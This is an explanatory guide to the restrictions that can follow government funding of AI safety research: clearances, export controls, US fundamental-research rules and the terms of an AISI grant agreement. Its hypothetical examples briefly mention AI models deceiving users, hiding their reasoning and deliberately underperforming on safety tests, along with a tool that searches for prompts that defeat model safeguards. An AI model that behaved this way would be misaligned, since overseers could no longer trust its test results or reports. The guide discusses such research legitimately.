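# Security restrictions on government-funded AI safety research: clearances, classification, export controls and the right to publish

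## How governments fund AI safety research and what restrictions can follow

Governments can use laws, contract terms and funding choices to limit who may do the AI safety research they fund, what those researchers may study and what they may publish. These security restrictions have become a practical concern for many researchers since 2023, when Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test advanced AI systems. Both institutes now describe their work largely in terms of national security.

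AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of them measure what models can do, such as whether a model can help an amateur break into a computer network or make working copies of itself. Other work is closer to engineering, mainly alignment (getting a system to behave as its makers intend) and control (keeping a system under oversight even if it doesn't behave quite as intended). The AI Security Institute, the British government's research body in the field, works on all of these and on how AI systems could sway people's views.

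Outside the AI companies, much of this research developed with money from a few philanthropists, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Relying on so few donors is risky, apart from any influence they may have over conclusions. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its charitable arm, the Future Fund, could no longer honour its grants to AI safety researchers. Governments are another source of money, and they can also provide things that most foundations cannot. The British institute, for example, has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, and AI companies let its staff examine leading models before release.

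### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute that November (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). The institute launched on 2 November, during the first international AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the launch put the taskforce "on a permanent footing". The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues found that all three were technical bodies with a clear safety remit and no regulatory powers. The lack of powers matters a good deal for publication, because an institute that cannot order a company to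 hand over a model has to negotiate for access.

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and, through a new team on criminal misuse, with the Home Office. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", though the name affects which topics get money.

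Engineers distinguish safety from security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All Anquan Is the Same", after the Chinese word that covers both), uses the British renaming to illustrate the difference. In this account, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that threats in those surroundings may do to the system. The ministers' list fits neither definition neatly, since a terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack is not attacking the chatbot. The ministers meant national security and crime. Describing AI risk mainly as a threat to the state from cyberattack, biological weapons or foreign rivals is a security framing, and it shapes what governments fund and who may know the results.

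AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up the department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Anyone who holds an award from before the move should find out which officials now exercise the funder's rights under it.

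AISI's budget is large by the standards of the field. DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain its existing operations. The government added £120 million in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists this sum under "AI Security", beside £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence schemes. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports the same sum in the Budget of 28 October.

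The American institute has had less money and has changed its name more often. The US Department of Commerce (2023) founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and left it inside NIST, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order's uneven results. The centre's 2026 announcement of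 agreements with AI companies uses the older abbreviation, CAISI.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). That puts the British budget at about $80 million, or roughly £60 million, so the comparison seems to leave out Britain's extra £120 million. Araujo and colleagues gave the same $10 million figure for 2024/25, when the American institute had around a dozen staff.

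It is clearer who funds CAISI than who runs it. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre, and that three of its senior staff were to report to them. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal and under way, and the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear that officials will mute findings to suit the tech industry, while others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre prominence and money. The department named on an agreement may no longer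 be the one making the decisions.

### Four routes from the treasury to the researcher

Public money reaches AI safety research by way of government jobs, grants, contracts and evaluation agreements.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and does much of its research itself. These staff are civil servants, and their employer decides what they can release. In return for accepting this control, they can work on models that outsiders cannot access. Security experience is common across the organisation, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

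A grant supports research that the applicant proposes and carries out elsewhere. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it is putting more than £15 million into grants. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 to universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the fund's total value at £5 million. AISI's *Grants* page sets out the procedure. Applicants send in an expression of interest, and those shortlisted revise their full proposals with an AISI "research sponsor". Winners receive between £50,000 and £200,000, sign a grant funding agreement, attend regular progress meetings, and report against financial and other measures. AISI pays them monthly in arrears, after they have reported on their milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases.

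CAISI's published list of functions does not include a grant scheme. American academics are more likely to get public funding from the National Science Foundation or a defence research agency, each with its own terms.

Under a contract, the government buys something it has specified, such as a set of test questions that measure a model's knowledge of virology. It decides whether the result is acceptable, and it often acquires wider rights over the data and the report than a grant-maker would ask for. Researchers tend to call both grants and contracts "funding", but a contractor who wants to publish may find that the government regards the findings as a product it has paid for.

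An evaluation agreement is a voluntary agreement under which an AI company gives a government body access to its models and the government supplies people to test them. In May 2026 CAISI signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Companies frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

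Work under evaluation agreements usually carries the heaviest restrictions, because both the company and the government have reasons to keep results quiet. The company has trade secrets and a product launch to protect, and the government may not want to publish a demonstration that a particular model helps with a particular weapon. Most of the people who do this work are government staff or contractors to whom the government has given access, so they also have duties under their own employment terms or contracts. For a researcher who stays at a university, a contract is normally more restrictive than a grant. This ranking is only a rule of thumb, since a grant with a veto over publication is more restrictive than a contract without one.

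### The restrictions themselves

Six kinds of restriction come up repeatedly. The examples below are invented, but ordinary.

| Restriction | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A government decision that information is secret, so that only cleared people with a need to know may see it | Testers find that a model can supply a missing step in making a nerve agent. Officials classify the finding, and the public report leaves it out. |
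| Security clearance | Official permission, given after vetting, to see classified information | A postdoctoral researcher designs a test but has no clearance, and so cannot read the classified results. |
| Controlled unclassified information | US government information that is not secret but whose sharing law or policy restricts | An agency lends a university a list of weak points in a water company's software. The team must keep the list on approved computers. |
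| Pre-publication review | A duty to show a text to the funder or the state before publication, for comment, deletion or approval | A team sends its draft to the funder a month before a conference deadline. |
| Export control | Law that requires a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go to certain countries or people | A laboratory in Boston needs a licence before it emails controlled chip-design data to a colleague abroad. |
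| Intellectual-property terms | Clauses that settle who owns the code, data and inventions from a project, and who may use them | A university owns the testing tool it built, but the government may use the tool free of charge. |

Two of these restrictions are easy to misunderstand. Controlled unclassified information requires no clearance, but a paper that depends on it may be just as hard to publish as one that depends on classified information. Pre-publication review may give the funder only a right to comment, in which case researchers can publish without acting on the comments, or it may give the funder a right to approve, which lets it block the paper.

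US export controls can apply even when data stays in the country. If a US laboratory shows controlled chip-design data to a foreign doctoral student, the law treats this as an export to the student's country, known as a deemed export. Much university science is exempt because it counts as fundamental research, which US rules define as science and engineering research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. A university that accepts a funder's veto over publication may lose that exemption for the project, and would then have to check which foreign students may see the research.

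### Contract, law and the choice of topics

Some restrictions apply only because someone agreed to them in a contract. These include most pre-publication review requirements, intellectual-property terms and duties to report progress. Researchers can read these terms before signing and try to negotiate them, and a university's lawyers will often have seen the same clauses before.

Export controls are general law. They apply to a laboratory whether its money comes from the state, a foundation or the researcher, and no grant officer can waive them. The source of the money can still affect how other laws apply. US classification rules, for instance, are aimed at information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it. A government contract can therefore expose a result to a secrecy decision that would be unlikely to affect the same result under a private grant.

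Of the restrictions that can follow government funding, influence over the choice of topics leaves the least written record. In 2025 the British government announced that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. CAISI's remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs its national-security evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Neither statement forbids research on any topic, but researchers who need funding will notice them and may drop an idea before an official can reject it. The Challenge Fund's sponsors help to revise proposals before the final decision, which may well improve the proposals but can also let the sponsors influence what is studied.

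Reading the publication clause is therefore only the first step in judging an award. The recipient also has to ask who can stop the work, change it or keep it unpublished. If an agreement pays monthly in arrears, an official can delay a team's salaries by rejecting a milestone report, even if the official leaves the team's paper unchanged. A company that lends its model for testing can refuse to lend the next one. In Washington, the person who decides may work in an office that the agreement doesn't mention.

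## Checking whether a project counts as fundamental research

Many American restrictions on unclassified research depend on whether a project counts as fundamental research, a status that exempts much university science from export controls. Whether a project qualifies depends largely on the terms the researchers have accepted, so it is best to check before accepting them.

### The Corson report and Directive 189

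The test comes from a Cold War dispute about Soviet use of American science. In 1982 a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, studied the problem for the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it relevant to weapons, but very little of it from universities or open publication. The panel expected tight controls to slow American science and preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy".

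It recommended that the government leave university research entirely unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military applications, or it had both civil and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
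- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Some research that met all four criteria would still not warrant classification. For this small "gray area", the National Academies panel proposed letting the government bar nationals of certain countries from a project and take 60 days to review manuscripts before publication. During that time, officials could request changes but not order them. The panel also wanted the government to keep a regular count of the restrictions it imposed.

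The Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called National Security Decision Directive 189, covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. If national security requires an agency to control the results, the agency must classify them. It must consider classification before making an award and review its awards periodically afterwards. It may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

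That exception leaves plenty of room for restrictions, because export controls rest on statutes and Congress can pass more. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in Physics Today, welcomed the directive as a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum to the Cabinet.

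The directive is still in force. The law firm Mayer Brown described it as "still-current" in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), and defence contracts still refer to it. But it is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress. It also doesn't cover privately funded work, whose main protection comes from the export regulations.

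### The export rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technical information that have both civil and military uses. The provision on fundamental research is 15 CFR 734.8, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*.

The provision takes technology and software outside the regulations if they result from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. It also requires that researchers ordinarily publish and share such results, and that those doing the work "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". Applied work can qualify, and so can work that no journal will publish, because the intent to publish is enough, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

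Research counts as intended for publication only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. A sponsor can still review the draft first, but only for one of a few permitted purposes.

| Term in the agreement | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| The sponsor checks solely that publication won't compromise patent rights, and delays it only temporarily | They keep the status |
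| The sponsor checks solely for proprietary information that it gave the researchers | They keep the status |
| A federal agency, or a research centre that the government funds for the purpose, reviews its own scientists' work | They keep the status |
| The agreement mentions export law, or notes that the government can classify research | They keep the status |
| The sponsor can refuse publication for commercial reasons | They lose the status until the restriction ends |
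| The US government can withhold permission to publish | They lose the status until the team has met the condition and is free to publish |
| The US government limits foreign nationals' part in the project, or their access to unpublished results | They lose the status until the team has met the condition and is free to publish |
| The researchers volunteer for US government review | They have the status once the researchers release them in line with the review |

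The special treatment of government review applies only to review by the US government. An American university with a grant from Britain's AISI would have to treat AISI as an ordinary sponsor. If the grant let AISI block a paper on security grounds, the researchers would have accepted a publication restriction, and their results would not count as fundamental research for as long as it lasted.

The exclusion also covers only the results of the research. According to *Fundamental Research*, from SLAC, a national laboratory at Stanford, it does not cover controlled technology or software released to the team for the work. Equipment is not covered either, so a team that ships a server abroad has to follow the ordinary export rules.

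Researchers can lose fundamental research status by withholding results to prevent misuse. Suppose a team publishes a paper on how models deceive their users but holds back the prompts that worked best, because other people could misuse them. Once researchers decide to restrict technology, it becomes subject to the EAR if it is of a kind the regulations cover. Although withholding the prompts was responsible, the team now has to check whether the EAR covers them, which it would not have to do if it had published them.

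Losing fundamental research status does not in itself mean that anyone needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown, that depends on the nature of the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and what the recipient will do with it. Much of what AI safety researchers produce is probably too general to appear on a control list, but the university still has to check, and to check again as the work changes.

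The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military technology, set a similar test. According to Oklahoma State University, university research does not count as fundamental if the researchers accept other restrictions on publishing their results, or if the US government funds the work and applies specific controls on access and dissemination.

### The defence contract clause

Under the export rule, researchers may publish unless they agree to restrictions on publication, but some defence contracts prohibit disclosure by default. *Disclosure of Information* (2016), clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Department's procurement rules (DFARS), forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about any part of the contract, or any related programme, to anyone outside its organisation. Release is allowed only if the information is already public, if the contracting officer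 (the official who manages the contract) has approved it in writing, or if the officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research under Directive 189.

A contractor who needs approval must ask at least 10 business days before the release. The clause sets no deadline for the answer.

Contracting officers insert the clause when the contractor will receive or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". An official could easily decide that a test showing how an AI system helps with cyberattacks fits this description. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, kept the clause when it rewrote the procurement rules in June 2026, in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). In July it replaced this version, mainly to comply with a court order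 about the Chinese company Alibaba and to suspend part of a cybersecurity certification scheme.

To qualify for the fundamental-research exception, a project must involve no "covered defense information", which includes the controlled unclassified information that a contractor handles for the department. Officials, the contractor and the researchers must negotiate the project's scope. The officer must then determine that the project is fundamental research when it is added to the statement of work, either before the award or in a later contract modification. A team that first raises the matter when its paper is ready will have to ask for approval to publish, like any other contractor.

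One clause of this kind can remove the protection from a whole project. For example, a university might accept a defence contract to build five tests for AI agents, one of which uses sensitive data about military networks. Unless someone negotiates an exception, the clause covers "any part of this contract", so the team needs approval to publish on all five tests, including the four that use only public data. Because the officer can refuse, the researchers have accepted a restriction on publication, and none of the five sets of results counts as fundamental research under the export rule. Foreign students who could have worked freely on four of the tests now need an export check for each.

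The clause can apply to a university laboratory that has only dealt with a private company, not the Pentagon, because contractors must include a similar requirement in every subcontract.

The best remedy is to divide the work. Under Department of War guidance reissued in June, an officer can treat a specified portion of the contract as fundamental research if both the determination and the contract record the division. Keeping the sensitive task separate only in practice does not give researchers this protection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) uses a checklist to ask whether "your project" is subject to publication approval or to citizenship limits on the team, and a university's export office is likely to ask much the same.

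### A worked example

Suppose a team at an American university has a federal grant to measure how often an AI model deceives its users. Two of the team's doctoral students are Chinese nationals. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights.

The university's export office first looks at the type of work. Measuring a model's behaviour is science, and people in the field ordinarily publish such measurements. The office then reads the grant, which requires annual reports and an acknowledgement of the funder, and includes a reminder to obey export law. None of this restricts publication. Because the team intends to publish and is free to do so, its results are outside the regulations.

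The office still has to check what the team is using. The weights are already public, and the regulations don't cover published technology and software, apart from some encryption software. The two students can work on every part of the project. They can also send the draft to co-authors abroad, since the *Code of Federal Regulations* (2018) counts a manuscript as published once its authors submit it to co-authors or journal reviewers intending to make it public.

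Now an AI company offers the same team an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. The grant hasn't changed, but the office has to repeat the test.

The check begins with what the company is handing over. If the team receives weights or documents about the model's training, it is receiving unpublished technology, and letting the students see it could be a deemed export. If the team only sends the model questions over the internet, the company releases much less. The office should ask the company how it classifies the model under the export rules, because the controls can change quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Commerce Department never enforced it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).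 The department can still act against particular models. In June 2026, a letter from the department led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models.

Next, the office reads the publication terms. Suppose the company may review the draft for 30 days, solely to remove confidential information it supplied, such as details of the model's design. The export rule permits that kind of review, and the results still count as fundamental research.

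Many confidentiality agreements go further and treat everything the recipient learns from the product as confidential. Suppose the team finds that the model hid its reasoning in 8% of trials. If the company can delete that figure, which came from the team and not the company, the review no longer fits the exception, whatever the clause is called. The same is true if the company can delay the paper until the model's launch for commercial reasons.

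The exception covers review by "a sponsor of research". The provision also leaves unclear whether a company that lends a model but pays nothing is a sponsor. A cautious university would raise this with its lawyers before relying on the exception.

If the team signs the broader agreement, its results become subject to the regulations for as long as the restriction lasts. The 8% figure probably doesn't count as "technology", which the regulations define, roughly, as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A detailed account of how the company's training methods led to the deception is more likely to count. The office has to settle this before the two students join the project's meetings. If the company later launches the model and lifts the restriction, the results will count as fundamental research again, but the students may have moved to other work by then.

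The team can avoid most of this if the agreement limits confidential information to material that the company supplies and marks as confidential, and lets the team publish its own measurements after a fixed period. The team should also keep the open-weight study out of the agreement, so that a dispute about the company's model cannot delay a paper on a public model.

### Attempts to narrow the protection in 2025 and 2026

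Recent American measures have mostly restricted the people and institutions that researchers may work with, without changing the definition of fundamental research. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 renewed a limit on funding for fundamental research. According to the Association of American Universities' summary, *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, the limit applies if an individual receives support from an institution on the "1286 list", the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions it considers a security concern. The act also bars federal grant recipients from using equipment or services from certain biotechnology companies in federally funded work, which could affect a team that runs laboratory studies of AI and biological weapons.

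Mayer Brown reports that the NSF now restricts awards for people and institutions with links to "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" and requires research-security training. The NSF has also announced a stricter policy, which the House Select Committee on China described as forthcoming. The committee said the policy would stop senior staff on NSF awards from collaborating on the funded research with institutions on government restricted lists.

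Other measures were only proposals. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would deny federal money for fundamental research conducted with a broad group of Chinese institutions. The Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act would extend the NSF's approach to the whole government. A more intrusive amendment to the 2026 defence act, which failed, would have made universities track some researchers on Pentagon grants after they left and report any later work with foreign entities of concern.

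The White House may go further. Its August 2026 science and technology strategy seeks new ways of protecting American research, according to *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026). A strategy does not change the terms of existing grants. The November 2026 rule on semiconductors, however, has legal force and amends Part 734, the part of the regulations that contains the fundamental-research provision. The rule's official summary covers chips and data centres and doesn't mention fundamental research, but anyone relying on 734.8 should check the current text.

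### The British exemption

Britain has no equivalent of Directive 189. The closest statutory protection is section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002, which bars ministers from using export controls to regulate the communication of information "in the ordinary course of scientific research", unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it needs to. An Act of Parliament is harder to withdraw than a presidential directive, but this one limits only export controls and does not stop a British funder from putting a publication veto in a grant agreement.

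Britain's export control lists also exempt "basic scientific research". The term means experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. A separate exemption covers information already in the public domain.

The British test therefore depends on the purpose of the research, while the American one depends mostly on the freedom to publish. A British team that studies why models learn to deceive has a good claim to the exemption, even under a confidentiality agreement. If the same team builds a deception detector for a company to install, its aim is practical, so it probably can't use the exemption even if it plans to publish everything. It can rely on the public-domain exemption once the work is published, but not when it emails an unpublished method to a colleague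 in another country. These exemptions matter only if the technology is on a control list or could help a weapons programme.

The word "basic" can exclude more than scientists expect. The British definition comes from European Union law. In 2013 a Dutch court applied the EU version to Ron Fouchier's experiments on how bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. It held that the work had a practical aim and that Fouchier had needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied. AI safety research often has a practical aim too, so relying on this exemption alone is risky.

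British laboratories also have an advantage, because Britain has no general deemed-export rule and its controls apply mainly when technology leaves the country. A foreign student in London can usually see technical information that the same student could see in Boston only under a licence, though other British rules on foreign researchers may apply.

### Should research be open unless it is classified?

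Supporters of Directive 189 value a clear line between classified research and everything else. Researchers can find out whether their work is restricted before they accept money or recruit students. Officials who want to keep a result secret have to make a formal decision and answer for it, whereas they can easily apply a vague label such as "sensitive". The Corson panel also favored restraint in imposing controls because universities have no good way of monitoring where information and people go, and a determined foreign government can usually get the same information elsewhere.

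These arguments are strong for research on open-weight models. Such work fails the panel's fourth condition, because laboratories worldwide can download the model and repeat the tests. Secrecy would mostly hinder the people trying to fix the problem. The arguments are weaker for an unreleased American model, which may meet all four conditions if one reads "Soviet Union" as a present-day rival.

The bright line works badly when nobody can foresee the danger. In 2001, Australian scientists seeking a way to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. No official would have classified that project at the start. The Congressional Research Service (2006) observed that the publications then causing security concerns fell outside the fields that classification and export controls had traditionally covered. AI safety researchers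 have the same difficulty, perhaps routinely, because they often test a model to find out what it can do.

Directive 189 tells agencies to keep reviewing their awards, so an agency can classify a result that turns out to be dangerous. But researchers may have shared the result before the agency reviews it. Classification can also shut out the foreign members of the team that made the discovery and the engineers who need to repair the model, and it is unlikely to cover privately funded work.

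The panel's 60-day review would deal with part of this problem. It would give officials time to notice a dangerous result and classify it if necessary, while leaving the final decision on unclassified work with the university. But accepting such a review is risky under the current export rule. Section 734.8 does not include a security review without a veto among the sponsor reviews it expressly permits or among its examples of national security controls. A university that agreed to one would need a written opinion from the Commerce Department or would have to rely on its lawyers' judgment.

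## Reading the grant agreement: a UK example

Researchers' freedom to publish depends largely on the terms they sign, which for a British government grant are usually in a grant funding agreement. AISI has published a template of this agreement from the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on AI alignment and control that opened in July 2025. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the money came from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists.

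The template, DSIT's *The Alignment Project Grant Funding Agreement*, consists of a letter with the sums and dates, 30 clauses of standard terms, and annexes for project details. It sets no conditions on nationality or security clearance. It mentions national security once, in a clause on changes of ownership, and export control once, in a general duty to obey the law. The terms most likely to restrict a safety researcher are ordinary ones about confidentiality, reputation and money.

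### Finding the version that applies

The template applies only to projects that DSIT funds, and other coalition members may use agreements with different terms. Even a DSIT grant may depart from the template, because officials write a letter for each project, and the letter prevails wherever it conflicts with the standard terms. The recipient's application ranks below both, so a team's promise in its application to release all its code gives it little protection against a contrary term in the letter.

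The published file also needs tidying. Many of its cross-references point to a "paragraph 0" that doesn't exist, including the one that should identify the funder's powers after a default. A drafter's query is still in the margin beside the list of defaults. A university should ask for a clean copy before its lawyers start work.

This template is still on the project's website, but applications have closed. AISI doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026, but it plans more academic grants. Those will probably need a new agreement because the template's contracting party, DSIT, has been broken up. The UK Space Agency's *IBF Call 3 Grant Funding Agreement Template* already names the new business and science department. AISI has moved to the Cabinet Office, but on 30 November its website still described it as part of DSIT, beneath de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy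 Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The Cabinet Office's model for all departments, *Grant Funding Agreement* (2025), shares many definitions with the AISI template. Comparing the two helps distinguish wording AISI chose from wording civil servants routinely use.

### Ownership and publication

Clause 17.2 gives the recipient all rights in the material it produces. Under clause 5.3.1, the recipient of a government research grant can charge the cost of publishing and publicising its results to the grant. The grant manager, an official, decides whether a grant counts as a research grant. A university project would very likely count, but a team that plans to pay journal fees should get the grant's status confirmed in writing.

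No clause requires researchers to submit papers for approval. The publicity clause requires them to acknowledge the funder, name the programme and use the logo. The template defines "Publication" broadly enough to include a public comment about the funder, but never uses the term. The Cabinet Office model contains a similar definition, so this one is probably a leftover. If a signed agreement uses the term in a clause, the recipient should find out what that clause requires.

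AISI has been less definite when answering applicants. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an applicant asked whether publications would need any approval. AISI replied that it would settle any restrictions "on a case-by-case basis", depending on the funding source and type of project, and told applicants to check with their research sponsors. The answer is vague partly because the coalition includes venture capital investors with trade secrets to protect. Still, a researcher can't rely on the template alone, because an official could add a restriction to the letter.

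Two standard terms could also delay a release. Clause 18.3 requires the funder's written consent before the recipient sells, transfers or otherwise disposes of an "Asset" that it acquired or improved with the grant. The template defines an asset as anything "purchased or developed using the Grant", though the drafters presumably had laboratory equipment in mind. Read literally, the definition could include a dataset, and giving that dataset to another laboratory could count as a transfer. The separate clause on intellectual property is a good argument against this reading, but the template doesn't rule it out.

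Clause 2.3 requires the recipient to tell the funder immediately about any event that could damage the funder's reputation. Suppose a team finds that a test AISI relies on gives misleading results. A paper reporting this might well embarrass AISI, so a cautious university could decide it has to warn officials before publication. This clause would not give them the right to stop the paper.

### Information developed with AISI staff

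The confidentiality clause, 12.1, is more likely to give the funder a veto. The recipient may not disclose confidential information "belonging to the Authority" (the funder) without prior written consent. The only general exception is for people who work directly on the project and need to know the information.

The template defines confidential information broadly enough to cover most of a project's findings. The definition includes what one party tells the other, whether or not it is marked confidential, and information "developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities". It also includes anything derived from such information.

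For work the team does alone, the words "belonging to the Authority" should remove the problem. The team owns its material under clause 17.2, and the funder has agreed to pay for publication, so officials would struggle to argue that the findings belonged to them. The definition also appears in the Cabinet Office model, so AISI did not devise it to control safety research.

The agreement is harder to apply to joint work with AISI. The recipient owns material that it or its representatives produce, but AISI staff are not its representatives. The template has no rule on who owns what the two sides produce together, or on when information, as opposed to a copyright or a patent, "belongs" to one of them.

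Suppose a university team is testing whether AI models deliberately underperform on safety tests. Its research sponsor at AISI describes a scenario from an unpublished government test and writes a short script to run it. A postdoctoral researcher builds the main experiment of a paper on the scenario and script. The script probably belongs to the state, and the scenario is information that AISI disclosed. The team ran the experiment and wrote up the results, but the results derive from AISI's scenario. If that makes the funder a part owner of the results, the team needs its consent to publish.

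The duty does not cover information that was already public, that the team already held without restriction, or that it developed independently. Clause 12.4 also lets each side reuse techniques and ideas it has learned, as long as it doesn't disclose the other's confidential information. The postdoctoral researcher could use the idea behind the scenario in another study, but might not be able to describe it in the methods section.

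This situation could easily arise, because AISI offers projects an expert "to bounce ideas off throughout the project" and typically holds monthly calls with grant-holders. Few researchers record who suggested what. A shared log of contributions would help if a dispute arose later.

An American university has another reason to settle the point, because jointly developed findings could lose their status as fundamental research if AISI can withhold consent.

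### What the state can do with a tool or dataset

The recipient owns its work, but clause 17.3 gives the funder an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use it anywhere in the world. The funder can also sub-license these rights to others. It may use the material only "for the purpose of supporting other projects", but the template doesn't limit what those projects may be. Permitted uses include publishing the material and selling products that contain it.

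Suppose a team builds a program to search for prompts that defeat an AI model's safeguards. The state could pass the program to GCHQ, a defence contractor or an AI company without asking the team or paying it. The agreement doesn't limit the "other projects" to safety research, so an intelligence agency could use the program to attack a foreign government's AI system. The university could not withdraw the licence even if it objected.

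The licence is also non-exclusive, so the university can release the program, build on it or license it to others. But the university could not sell a company exclusive rights, because the state would keep its licence. That could put off investors if the team later wanted to start a business.

The state's right to publish a dataset may matter more than its right to use it. A team might collect thousands of prompts that draw dangerous answers from a model and decide to publish only a summary. Under the licence, the state could publish the whole set. A security institute seems unlikely to do that, but the decision would no longer be the team's alone. The team also has to check the rights in any material it took from elsewhere, since a university can't license an AI company's confidential data to the government.

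The definition of the licensed material has a more obvious fault. The equivalent definition in the Cabinet Office model covers material produced "in relation to the Funded Activities". The AISI template omits those words and covers everything that the recipient or its representatives produce during the funding period. If the recipient is a university, a literal reading could include a historian's new book. Another clause confirms that the university owns unrelated work, but ownership doesn't determine whether the state has a licence to use it. A court would probably read the definition more narrowly, but it would still be better to restore the missing words.

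There is a reasonable case for a broad licence. Taxpayers have paid for the work, and AISI can't do much with a new test if it must negotiate with a university each time it runs the test or shares it with another country's institute. These reasons support free use for safety testing more than they support selling the work or using it in an attack.

### Powers over scope, money and reputation

The funder may change the project's scope or budget without the recipient's agreement by giving "reasonable written notice" (clause 2.4), but the recipient may not change the project at all (clause 2.2). The letter also lets the funder cut the grant or rewrite the performance measures after monthly reviews. If a team's early results pointed to a problem that officials preferred not to pursue, the officials could move the team to other work for the remaining months.

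Other public funders have less power to change a grant's terms. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, also belongs to the coalition. Its *Standard Grant Agreement* (2024) says that ARIA must ask the recipient to agree to a change in terms, and that the recipient may not unreasonably refuse.

The template also lets the funder restrict the recipient's other funding. The recipient must declare any "match funding", meaning money from someone else towards the same project. Under clause 3.5, the funder can refuse to let the recipient accept it and doesn't have to give a reason. Clause 23.1.6 makes it a default to obtain any funding from an organisation whose activities the funder, acting reasonably, considers likely to bring the project or the funder into disrepute. This clause appears to cover a donation to any part of the university, not only money for the project.

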